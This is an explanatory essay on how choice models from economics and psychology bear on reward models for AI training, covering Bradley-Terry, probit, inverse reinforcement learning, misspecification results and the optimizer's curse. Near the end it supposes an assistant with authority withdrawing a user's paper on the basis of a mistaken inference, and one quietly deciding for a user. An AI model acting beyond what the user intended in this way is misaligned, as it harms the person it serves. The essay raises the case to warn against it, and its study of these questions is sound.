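The equivalence with the Borda count also holds only if the reward model can give every response any score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features. They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit of such a model can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the second, because a weight that improves the fit for other pairs can reverse the order of this one. The proof does not show how common such cases are. A neural network is more flexible than a weighted sum of features chosen in advance, but its final layer usually computes a weighted sum of features learned by earlier layers.

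Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, partly defend current practice. Usually only one rater judges each pair, so every observed win rate is 0 or 100 per cent. They show that a reward model fitted to such data gives the top score to a response that beats all its rivals, if there is one. But the response that wins in the collected labels may not be the majority's favourite. If a different random rater judges each pair in the example, A wins both of its comparisons only 30 per cent of the time. When several raters judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend fitting the model to the majority's choice instead of the individual answers. That would put A first, but it would also treat A's narrow win over B the same as B's unanimous win over C.

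Siththaranjan and colleagues' own repair, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of scores for each response instead of a single one. In one version, each response has a mean score m and a standard deviation s, and

P(A beats B) = Φ((mA − mB) / √(sA² + sB²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. This is Thurstone's law with unequal dispersions and uncorrelated fluctuations, so it restores a feature of the 1927 model that Case V and Bradley-Terry had dropped.

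They tested the method on a data set from Anthropic in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward models had no information about which standard applied to which pair. The version with means and standard deviations attributed 89 per cent of the variation in scores to the responses when trained only on helpfulness judgements, and 77 per cent when trained only on harmlessness judgements. This fell to 53 per cent when it was trained on both, so the method had detected that information was missing.

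They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful response to a safe one 25 per cent of the time. For a second version of the new method, which estimates the whole distribution of scores, the rate was 32 per cent when they compared average scores. It fell to 13 per cent when they compared responses more cautiously, using the 1st percentile of each one's score distribution. Accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66 per cent, against 68 per cent for the ordinary model.

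Procaccia and colleagues cite several proposals from 2024 for personalised reward models, which are closer to the marketers' approach. These models suit an assistant that can adapt its style to each user, but they are less useful when a developer has to choose one policy for everyone, such as when to refuse a request.

### Similar options

The nested logit model sorts options into groups, called nests, whose members share part of their random term. One nest might contain all the buses. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 describes how similar the members are, and the value of a nest as a whole is

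λ × log(sum over its members of exp(v / λ))

Suppose a car and two bus lines each have a value of 0. The car's share is then 1 / (1 + 2^λ), which is a third if λ is 1, as in the basic logit model. It rises to 41 per cent at λ = 0.5 and approaches half as λ approaches 0, when the two lines are perfect substitutes. Nesting the bus lines together thus corrects the red-bus/blue-bus error, but the analyst has to choose the nests in advance, and IIA still applies within each one.

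A probit model with correlated random terms needs no nests. It draws the terms from a joint normal distribution, so any two options can be similar to any degree. With ten options, the analyst must estimate up to 44 variances and correlations. The choice probabilities have no simple formula, but simulation methods developed in the late 1980s solved much of the computing problem that McFadden had described in 1976.

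In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) studied whether reward models could use correlated probit, and proved that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal the correlations. Suppose people like three dishes equally on average. Every pair then splits 50–50, whether or not the same people tend to like the same dishes. Choices among all three reveal more, because if two of the dishes are so similar that each person values them equally, the other dish gets half of the choices instead of a third.

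They also proved that best-of-three choices provide enough information to estimate all the correlations. The number of choices required grows roughly with the square of the number of items, so ten times as many items need about 100 times as many choices. A language model can write an almost unlimited number of responses, so estimating a separate correlation for every pair is impractical. A reward model would have to predict the correlations from the text of the responses.

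Developers sometimes collect suitable data and then discard the useful part. Tang and Feng (2025) note in *Beyond Pairwise* that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by having annotators rank several responses to each prompt and then converting each ranking into pairs. Many academic studies score several responses and keep only the best and the worst.

So far the gains on real data are small. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used each person's ranking of four sushi dishes, films or jokes to predict their choice between two others. Across 16 combinations of data set and input features, the probit model fitted to best-of-three choices had the same median accuracy as the logit model in 14, to the nearest percentage point. It was 2 points better in one and 1 point worse in the other. The probit model fitted to pairs was less accurate than logit in all 16, so the more flexible model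 did worse without the data it needs. The gain was much larger on simulated data with strong correlations and equal average values, where probit was 79 per cent accurate and logit 50 per cent.

Correlations may matter more for choosing a set of options than for choosing one. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues fitted several random utility models, and all of them picked fatty tuna for a one-item sushi menu. For a menu of two, logit picked fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which have the highest average values but mostly please the same people. The best-of-three probit model included sea urchin, which divides opinion and appeals to people who care less for tuna. An AI system that gives everyone the same answer resembles the one-item menu, where the repair made no difference. The repair could help a system that shows several drafts or learns a user's tastes from a few earlier choices.

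Near-duplicates cause a different problem for reward models. In the earlier example, where raters rank A, B, C or B, C, A, the data might contain nine almost identical versions of A because a language model keeps writing the same kind of answer. If raters compare all pairs equally often, each version of A wins 51 per cent of its comparisons on average and B wins 50.5 per cent, so the versions of A now outrank B. B still beats C every time, but those wins are now a small share of its comparisons. The duplicates would do no harm if all raters shared one set of Bradley-Terry values, as the pooled model wrongly assumes.

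Procaccia and colleagues proved that the standard method has this weakness and proposed weighting each response by how unusual it is. The weight is the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data, so near-duplicates split a weight between them. The researchers demonstrated the effect with descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard method, but hardly changed the scores when the weights were used.

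The weights depend on how the developer measures the distance between two texts and defines the space of possible responses. Procaccia and colleagues do not claim the problem is common, and they note that real descriptions of Paris may not fall into such distinct categories.

### Unequal noise

When two groups have different estimated weights, they may have different tastes, or one may choose more randomly. In 1993 the marketing researchers Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test to distinguish these explanations. Suppose the weights are −0.05 per minute and −0.40 per dollar in one group, and −0.025 and −0.20 in the other. The second group's weights are both half as large, which is what the same tastes with twice the noise would produce. The analyst fits a single set of weights to both groups, with a scale parameter for the ratio of their noise levels, and checks whether separate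 weights would fit significantly better.

This requires only one more parameter, but it has to assume that proportional weights reflect noise rather than weaker preferences. Later models let the noise vary with question difficulty or between individuals, but have the same ambiguity.

The standard loss function for reward models has no scale parameter, so it weights careful and careless raters equally. Distributional preference learning allows the noise to differ between responses, but not between raters. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, addresses a related problem. The logistic link function, the curve that converts a gap in value into a choice probability, may itself be wrong. Kallus assumes only that a bigger gap never makes the better response less likely to win, and estimates the curve from the data. Econometricians have studied such "semiparametric" models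 since the 1970s, mainly to estimate the weights of a few attributes. Kallus uses them to directly train a policy, which could be a language model.

In a simulation, Kallus varied the true curve from logistic to one that is almost flat for small gaps in value. An option valued half a point higher won 88 per cent of comparisons under the first curve, but only 51 per cent under the last. Direct preference optimisation, which assumes a logistic curve, did well when the true curve was logistic and got worse as it moved away from that shape. The best of Kallus's three methods did at least as well throughout. A small test with a language model, Qwen3-0.6B, showed a similar but noisier pattern. Kallus generated the choices artificially in both tests, so they show that assuming the wrong curve can do damage, but not how far real raters depart from the logistic curve.

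Kallus also sets a fixed limit on how far training may move the system from its starting point. Only the proportions of the scores then matter, not their size, so careless raters no longer reduce how far the system moves. But the method still fits one curve to all comparisons, so it does not handle pairs that are unusually easy or hard to judge, which was part of the problem with the $99 and $100 hotel rooms.

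Kallus considers dropping that restriction too, and assuming only that the better response wins more than half the time. Comparisons would then show which response is better, but measuring how much better would generally require a further assumption about the noise, except in simple cases such as weighted sums.

### Ignored features and shortlists

Choice modellers handle ignored features by asking respondents what they ignored, or by adding a latent class in which a feature has no weight. In the example of the hotel where half the guests ignore breakfast, a two-class model would correctly predict that the hotel could raise the price of breakfast from $10 to $20 without losing breakfast customers.

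However, a weight of zero on breakfast may mean that the guest doesn't care about it, or that they would have valued it but missed it in a long list of features. The two kinds of guest choose identically in the survey, but only the second would be disappointed to find no breakfast. The same ambiguity arises in reward models when raters skip the references in a long answer. A low estimated value for accurate references may mean that raters don't mind errors, or that they didn't check the references.

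Distributional preference learning can detect an ignored feature only if some raters pay attention to it. If some raters check references and others don't, they will disagree about answers with false references, and the model will predict a wide range of scores for those answers. If nobody checks, the model will predict a narrow range of scores that is wrong.

Shortlists need a model with two stages. The economist Charles Manski gave the general formula in 1977:

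P(option) = sum over shortlists of P(shortlist) × P(option, given the shortlist)

If 40 per cent of shoppers never notice a brand, a basic logit model attributes the brand's low sales to low value, and the manufacturer may improve a product that only needed a better place on the shelf. The two-stage model can distinguish being overlooked from being valued less, but ten brands have 1,023 possible shortlists, so analysts need simplifying assumptions or data on which brands people noticed.

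This repair is less necessary for reward models, because a rater who compares two responses has both in front of them. It could become relevant if developers ask raters to choose among many responses, because raters may only skim some of them.

### Anchoring surveys to market data

Many surveys yield different preference weights from those implied by purchases. In 2010 Elea Feit, Mark Beltramo and Fred Feinberg published a method for combining the two kinds of data and tested it on minivan data. Survey answers and purchase records usually come from different people, who may not represent the same population. Feit and colleagues therefore assumed only that the relationship between a person's characteristics and their preferences was the same in both groups. For example, a parent of three would value an extra row of seats as much in the showroom as similar parents did in the survey.

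The combined model predicted held-out market choices better than either a model fitted to the survey alone or a combined model without the personal characteristics. The method needs individual purchase records and enough overlap between the features in the survey and those on sale. If nobody has been able to buy a feature, purchases can correct its value only indirectly, through its trade-offs with features people have bought.

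None of the reward-learning methods described above has such an anchor. They all learn from comparisons of responses, whether people, language models or simulations supply them. Developers could fit raters' comparisons jointly with other evidence they have about users, such as approval clicks and whether people come back. But an approval click is more like a second survey response than like buying a car and driving it for years, because users click moments after reading the model's answer, often before they have found out whether it was right.

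For some tasks, developers can check the outcome directly by running a program or comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. This is stronger evidence of correctness than market data, but it doesn't show how much people value correctness relative to clarity or brevity, and it isn't available for most of the advice people ask for. The closest equivalent to the minivan study would be to ask people about an answer after they had lived with the consequences, and use these later judgements to correct the weights in the reward model.

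### Better fit and better systems

A repair that improves a reward model's fit may have little effect on the system trained with it. Training depends mainly on the reward model correctly identifying the best responses, so predicting the win rate between two mediocre responses more accurately may change nothing. A repair that barely improves fit may also have a large effect, because a small error in a score can rank the wrong response first.

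Tang and Feng took three open language models, generated several responses to each prompt, and had an existing reward model rank them. They then trained the language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO) or with objectives derived from other choice models. The most successful of these objectives used the two best responses in order and a model based on ranks, in which the better of two responses wins with the same probability regardless of how much better it is. Other language models judged the results against reference answers. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which each trained system won, first with DPO and then with the rank-based method.

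| Language model | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40.2 → 53.0 | 41.2 → 42.0 | 32.6 → 37.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.1 → 59.8 | 58.0 → 55.6 | 59.9 → 60.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.9 → 37.6 | 23.3 → 29.6 | 16.8 → 16.9 |

The gains in the first column are weaker evidence for changing the choice model than they appear, because judges tend to favour longer answers. After adjustment for length, the gain almost disappears for Llama and becomes a loss for Gemma. Only Mistral keeps a clear advantage on that test, and it gains nothing on Arena-Hard. The pattern was similar when Tang and Feng used multinomial logit, McFadden's own model, to train Llama on the best of several responses. The unadjusted score rose from 40.2 to 48.1, but the adjusted score rose only from 41.2 to 41.3.

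How training uses a ranking seems to matter. When Tang and Feng split the same top-two rankings into pairs and trained Llama on all the pairs with DPO, it scored 29.6 on Arena-Hard, below the 32.6 it reached with ordinary DPO. With the two objectives designed for rankings, it scored 35.8 and 37.2. These results support keeping rankings whole, which requires no extra work from annotators who already rank the responses.

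The experiment is less informative about human inconsistency, because no humans took part. A single reward model supplied all the rankings by scoring each response, so they contained no circular preferences, disagreements between raters or careless answers. Mixed logit, probit and scale parameters were designed to solve these problems. A direct test would train two systems on the same people's comparisons, one with a basic Bradley-Terry model and one with a repaired model, then let those people use both long enough to find out which served them better.

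## Can a model predict choices well and still be wrong about what people want?

The values in a choice model are whatever numbers best reproduce the observed choices. If two sets of values predict nearly the same choices, the data are little evidence for one over the other, even if the two sets would lead to very different decisions on the person's behalf.

### Why wrong models often predict well

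Psychologists found in the 1970s that a prediction rule can have almost arbitrary weights and still work. Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) describes studies in which people predicted an outcome from a list of measurements. In one, graduate students acted as judges, guessing other students' first-year grades from ten measurements such as test scores and peer ratings. Researchers then fitted a linear model to each judge's guesses by finding the weighted sum of the ten measurements that came closest to them. These models predicted the real grades better than the judges did.

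One explanation was that the judges had a sound policy but applied it erratically, so a model could keep the policy and remove the noise. Choice modellers think about inconsistent choosers in much the same way. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this explanation by replacing the judges' weights with random ones that had the same signs, so a higher test score still counted in a student's favour. They drew 10,000 sets of weights for each study. The table shows the average correlation between predictions and outcomes in four studies, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

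| What people predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by teaching staff | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

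Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights or better, and equal weights did better still. So the models' success was not evidence that the judges' weights were sound.

Dawes explains this by a "flat maximum", meaning that accuracy hardly changes as the weights vary near their best values. Suppose X is an apartment's size and Y is its quietness, measured in comparable units and uncorrelated. One person values quiet twice as much as size, and another does the reverse. Their scores, X + 2Y and 2X + Y, still have a correlation of 0.80, so a model with the first person's weights would predict the second person's preferences fairly well.

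The result seems to hold as long as the qualities are not negatively correlated. If large flats are usually on noisy streets, with a correlation of −0.8 between size and quiet, the correlation between the two people's scores falls to zero. Wrong weights do much more harm when people have to give up one quality to get another than when the good options are good in every way.

McFadden attributes the success of simple models to people learning rules that keep their choices close to their own interest. In Access Magazine, he shows a map of the Bordeaux wine regions where an optical illusion makes St. Emilion look nearer than Margaux, although the distances are equal. Travellers who trusted their eyes might go to St. Emilion even if they preferred Margaux's wines. But people learn to distrust such impressions and add up the distances instead.

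Shoppers' rules of thumb can mislead anyone who infers values from choices. Suppose a shopper always buys the largest packet of rice because it is usually the cheapest per kilogram. A model that gives large packets a high value will predict these purchases well. If the shop starts charging more per kilogram for large packets, the model will keep predicting correctly until the shopper notices, even though the shopper is paying extra for a feature they never wanted. McFadden's forecast for BART was also right partly for the wrong reasons, so its accuracy did not validate the model behind it.

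### Procrastination and dull work

AI researchers study this problem in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. They usually assume noisy rationality, meaning that people are more likely to take better actions. For a single choice among a few options, this is the logit formula.

Steinhardt and Evans, two AI researchers who consider IRL a promising way to learn human values, illustrate its pitfalls with Alice, a procrastinator who has nine days to write a paper. The work is tedious and takes away 1 unit of value, finishing brings a reward R, and each day's delay reduces the reward very slightly. A fully rational person would do the work on day 1 or never, but Alice relaxes for eight days and writes the paper on the ninth.

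Steinhardt and Evans gave Alice's choices, one day at a time, to a model that assumes noisy rationality. After six days the model put a very high probability on R being less than 1, which would mean that Alice did not care enough about the paper to write it. When she finally wrote it, the model attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of R returned roughly to its starting value.

A second model allowed that Alice might give extra weight to whatever happens today, and it never became confident that she didn't care. To see why, suppose the paper is worth 10 to her and she counts everything after today at half its value. Working today counts as 1 against that, but working tomorrow seems to count as only 0.5, so every day she plans to start tomorrow. On the last day she can no longer put it off. The paper still seems worth 5 and the work counts as 1 against it, so she does it.

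Mistaken assumptions about what people know cause similar errors. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a model that assumes they knew the opening hours may infer that they wanted a walk.

In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but with two errors it would score lower than the false model. An assistant that relied on the false model would find additional boring tasks for the person, who did the original task only to reach the goal.

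One objection is that people study differently for an exam than for pleasure. Someone studying for an exam might concentrate on the topics most likely to come up, and a model that includes the exam should predict such details better. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but point out that a model closer to the real mechanism does not always predict better. For example, linguists describe sentences as trees, but models that predicted each word from the previous few did better than models built around trees.

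The objection is stronger when researchers have detailed records. A record of only the hours someone studied has no details to predict, but the person's notes and messages might mention the exam. But long histories of one person are rare, and most data are snapshots of many people. Steinhardt and Evans compare this to opinion polls. A 2-point rise in a candidate's support could mean that 2 per cent of voters switched to her, or that 6 per cent switched to her and 4 per cent switched away. RLHF comparisons are usually snapshots of many people too.

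### Which choices were mistakes?

Christiano argues that the problem would remain even with perfect data. Suppose developers had a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of experiences. They could then build a system that imitated the person exactly. But to build one that makes better decisions than the person, they would also need to know which choices to copy and which to correct. That requires a model of the person's errors, and predictive accuracy can't guide the choice of that model, because a system that predicts the person perfectly also predicts their mistakes.

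Suppose a doctor prescribes antibiotics to 30 per cent of patients with colds, although antibiotics do not work against cold viruses. The doctor may be mistaking some colds for bacterial infections, or may recognise the colds but want patients to leave satisfied. If both explanations imply the same probability of a prescription for every patient, prescription records cannot provide evidence for one over the other. But an AI system that diagnoses colds more accurately than the doctor, and is meant to serve the doctor's goals, should stop prescribing antibiotics for colds if the first explanation is true and continue if the second is.

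Christiano's examples of tasks that are probably too broad for a simple error model include designing a city and running a company.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a formal version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and errors, and an observer sees only the behaviour. Any reward function is compatible with any observed behaviour, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. Without assumptions about the planner, any course of action an AI system takes for the person risks at least half of the largest possible loss.

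Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and find that these absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and would behave the same way regardless.
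- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always chooses the best action.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always chooses the worst action.

Any sensible explanation of someone's choices has an opposite that is about equally simple, with both the reward and the planner reversed. In the Bradley-Terry model, for example, the probability of choosing A over B depends on μ × (a − b), where a and b are the values of the two options and a larger μ means less noise. If we change the signs of a, b and μ, every probability stays the same. The new model describes someone who wants the opposite of what we thought and tends to choose against their own wishes. Analysts exclude this possibility by requiring μ to be positive, an assumption about people that no set of choices could confirm.

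Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. Part of their argument is a conjecture that the sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones. They support it by pointing out how much detail a full account of human biases would need. Their measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, so they have to assume a reasonable one. They don't think the task is hopeless. People constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree, so they must share normative assumptions, which developers could try to build into their models.

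### How accurate does the model of the chooser have to be?

Every usable method makes some assumption about how people choose, so it matters how much damage a slightly wrong assumption does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports one discouraging result and one hopeful one.

The discouraging result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any data set, a person could exist whose behaviour is as close as we like to the assumed model in every situation, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof relies on the person deviating slightly from the model at exactly the actions in the data. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and there is no reason for real biases to line up with the actions a researcher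 records.

The hopeful result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters, so that it curves down at least at some minimum rate c away from a single peak. Hong and colleagues then prove that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between true and assumed behaviour

where the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Halving the divergence therefore halves the upper limit on the error.

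They tested the relationship in simple grid mazes and in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. In one test, they built a model of human play from ten people's games. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a model based on skilled play could give the wrong landing target. As the researchers moved the assumed behaviour step by step towards the players' real behaviour, the error in the inferred position of the pad shrank, with no sign that a small modelling error caused a large mistake.

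This test was easy because only one number was unknown, the position of the pad. The guarantee also does not directly cover neural reward models, whose log-likelihood is not concave in the network's weights.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models can tolerate with unlimited data. A model that assumes perfect rationality tolerates none. A model that assumes noisy rationality can still identify the person's best plan if, in every situation, the person takes the best actions more often than the others, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. If the analyst needs to rank all possible plans correctly, this model tolerates a wrong noise level but no other error.

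Alice fails even the weaker condition, because working on day 1 is best for her but she usually relaxes. Raters fail it too if most of them prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one.

Errors about how people discount future rewards are more serious in theory. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the error in an inferred reward on a scale from 0, where the reward ranks all plans correctly, to 1, where it ranks them in the opposite order. They proved that if the analyst's discount factor (the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now) is wrong by any amount, the error can be about 0.5 or more.

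Suppose, for example, that the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.99 but the true figure is 0.98. Add to the inferred reward a bonus of 990 for entering a certain room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At 0.99, the later penalty is worth 990 now, so the two cancel and the model's predictions do not change. At 0.98, the penalty is worth only 980, so each visit yields a net gain of 10. An assistant that used this reward with the correct discount factor would keep sending the person to a room they don't care about. Scaling up the bonus and penalty together would fit the data just as well and could make the net gain arbitrarily large.

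Few real systems would infer anything so contrived. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* suggests that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, but only if the restricted set still includes the true one. The discount result also matters little for raters who compare single answers, though it could matter more if they compare long series of actions whose good and bad effects come at different times.

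Skalse and Abate also prove that for a wide class of models, including noisy rationality, arbitrarily small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to very large errors in the reward. In the Bradley-Terry model, for example, people choose A 50.25 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.01 more than B, and 49.75 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.01 less. The behaviour is almost the same but the ranking is reversed. This matters little if people are nearly indifferent, but it may matter a lot if they care and choose almost at random, and choices alone cannot distinguish these cases.

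Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for using squared distance, because two rewards can be close by that measure and still rank plans in opposite orders. This matters more for rewards with many components than in Lunar Lander, where the distance between two landing sites has a clear meaning. The results are compatible, because their theorems cover what could go wrong in the worst case and the experiments tested only a few ordinary cases.

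### Contingent valuation

Economists have had a similar dispute, because they use surveys and choice models to set values for public policy as well as to forecast. In a contingent valuation survey, researchers ask people what they would pay for something no market sells, such as protecting a coastline they may never visit. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the economist Richard Carson and colleagues surveyed American households for the state government. The median household was willing to pay about $31 to prevent another such spill, which implied a total loss to the public of about $2.8 billion.

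In 1994 the economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman argued that surveys asking what people would pay to prevent environmental damage do not measure their preferences about that damage. If they did, people should offer more to prevent more damage. But in one survey, people offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from ponds of waste oil, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Diamond and Hausman suggested that many respondents were expressing support for a good cause or enjoying the thought of giving, and concluded that courts and governments should not rely on the results.

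Carson and other defenders replied that poor surveys produce this pattern and that most well-designed ones do not. The bird survey also told respondents that the deaths were much less than 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent or about 2 per cent of the bird population, which made the three cases sound alike. In 1996 Carson and colleagues compared survey values with values inferred from behaviour, such as what people spend to visit a lake. Across 83 studies, the survey values averaged about 11 per cent lower.

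This is good evidence for places that people use. It does not extend to the value of a coastline for people who will never go there, because nothing they do reveals it. These are the cases in which courts most need a survey. Even a perfect forecast of how people would vote on a tax to protect the coast would not settle the dispute, because they might be voting for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause. Hausman still considered the method hopeless in 2012, while Carson defended it as a practical alternative when there are no prices.

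### Welfare economics for inconsistent choosers

Economists who advise governments also need to measure the welfare of people whose choices are inconsistent. According to *The precision fallacy* (Thoma, 2026), the dominant approach is "preference purification". The economist treats the inconsistencies as mistakes, works out what consistent preferences the person would have without them, and uses those to measure the person's welfare.

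Thoma objects that there may be no such preferences to find. Suppose someone is choosing between two flats at the same price. One is small and tasteful with a short commute, and the other is large and tacky but close to nature. The person picks the first flat one day and the second the next. They care about all these features, but nothing in their attitudes determines how much extra commuting a tasteful kitchen is worth. A choice model would treat the flats as having nearly equal value. But this person might still waver if the larger flat gained another square metre, which would be enough to decide the matter for someone who was indifferent.

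Thoma accepts for the sake of argument that a rational person ought to settle on consistent preferences. That does not make one particular set of preferences correct, and economists who choose a set for people may introduce their own values. For example, advocates of nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any, tend to assume that consumers really prefer the healthier option.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's 2009 framework can leave such questions open. In its basic form, A is better for a person than B only if the person never chooses B when A is available. If the choice depends on the context and nobody can identify a clear mistake, such as a false belief, the framework leaves the options unranked. Thoma notes that it still gives recommendations when people choose consistently, and that Bernheim and colleagues have applied it to default options in pension plans.

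The disadvantage is that it may leave many options unranked. In a random utility model with Gumbel noise, every option is chosen some of the time. If someone picks A over B nine times out of ten in identical conditions, the economist must either leave A and B unranked or call the one choice of B a mistake, which again requires an error model.

### Does an AI assistant need the true values?

Forecasters can argue that they don't need to know people's true values. A transport planner needs to know how many people will take the train, and a hotel chain which rooms will sell. Neither loses anything by using a model that misstates people's values but forecasts accurately, as long as conditions stay similar.

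Some of an AI assistant's work, such as sorting email the way its user would, requires only good predictions. Skalse and Abate make the same point about imitation, where an inferred reward can be useful without matching the expert's real intentions. For many programming tasks, the user states the goal and tests show whether the program works, so the assistant does not have to infer much about the user's values.

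A model that predicts someone's choices correctly can still be a bad guide to acting on their behalf. On day 6, the model that assumes Alice is noisily rational implies that she doesn't care about her paper. A calendar could safely use this model to predict that she will relax on day 7. But an assistant with authority to manage her commitments might use it to withdraw the paper, which would be a serious mistake even though the prediction about day 7 was correct.

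The assistant could avoid this mistake by asking Alice first. Her answer is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, and the assistant has to assume that what she says is better evidence of her wishes than six days of relaxing. Most people would accept that normative assumption in this case. People also write a great deal about what they regret and consider mistakes. Developers can base an error model on this writing, whereas the designers of early transport models could not get such evidence from a record of bus and car trips.

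Asking users what they want works less well when they cannot recognise their mistake. Suppose a patient asks an assistant to compare two treatments, and prefers a confident but wrong answer to a correct one. The patient would confirm that preference if asked. To help, the assistant needs to know that the patient wants to recover, and that the patient's preference between the answers is a fallible guess about which one will help with that.

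If the user's values are unsettled, as in Thoma's example, the assistant has no true ranking to discover. It can remove flats that are worse in every respect, then explain how the others differ and let the user decide. If it showed only the flat with the slightly higher score, it would be deciding for them.

An assistant therefore needs a more accurate model of what the user wants the further its actions go beyond what the user would do or could check. RLHF already goes beyond imitation, because it favours the highest-scoring responses over the ones people would typically write.

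## Why is optimising against a choice model harder than predicting with it?

A forecaster applies a choice model to options that someone else has picked, such as a planned railway line. An optimiser picks the options that the model scores highest. An option can score highly because people value it or because the model overrates it, so the options it picks tend to be overrated.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, locate the problem in the error at the option the optimiser picks. Write u(y) for the true value of a response y, and r(y) for the reward model's score. The system picks the response p with the highest score, but the best response is b. The user loses u(b) − u(p), and because r(p) is at least as high as r(b),

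u(b) − u(p) ≤ [r(p) − u(p)] + [u(b) − r(b)]

The first bracket is how much the model overrates its pick, and the second is how much it underrates the best response. Neither bracket contains the model's average error. A reward model could predict thousands of new comparisons well and still be badly wrong about p, especially if the raters never saw anything like p. Liu and colleagues therefore warn that good predictions for the responses in the training data don't guarantee good results for the responses an optimised system produces.

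Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after a remark Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". At least four mechanisms can produce this effect, and some do far more harm than others.

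### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that an analyst who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. The errors average zero across all the options, but not for the chosen one, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to be chosen. Bidders for contracts face a similar "winner's curse", since the firm with the lowest bid has often underestimated its costs.

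If three options are equally good and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. This overestimate shrinks when the options differ in value, because errors are then less likely to determine which option is chosen. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that when the true values are 1 point apart, the average overestimate is 0.54, not the 0.22 they first calculated.

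Now suppose that true values also vary, and that true values and errors each follow a standard normal distribution, independently of each other. The table shows the averages for the option with the highest score, and the value of the option that a perfect model would have picked.

| Number of options | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
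| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

On average, half of the top-scoring option's score is luck, however many options there are. When an optimiser searches 10,000 options, the true value of the one it picks is on average 2.7 points below its score, but still higher than that of the one it would pick from 100. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, makes the same point, that the curse is an optimistic estimate rather than a bad decision.

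The estimate can still lead to a bad decision if acting on it costs something. A firm that pays 2.5 points to launch the best of 100 products expects to gain 1 point but loses 0.7. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) warns that analysts who use a fitted model to evaluate a new policy will overestimate its benefits for this reason. An AI developer who measures progress by the reward model's own score makes the same mistake.

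Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate towards the average, and shrinking less reliable estimates more. In the example above, this means halving every score, which removes the disappointment without changing the choice. The choice can change if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose option A scores 3 with an error variance of 4, and option B scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25. Shrinking gives 0.6 for A and 1.6 for B, so B is the better choice despite its lower original score.

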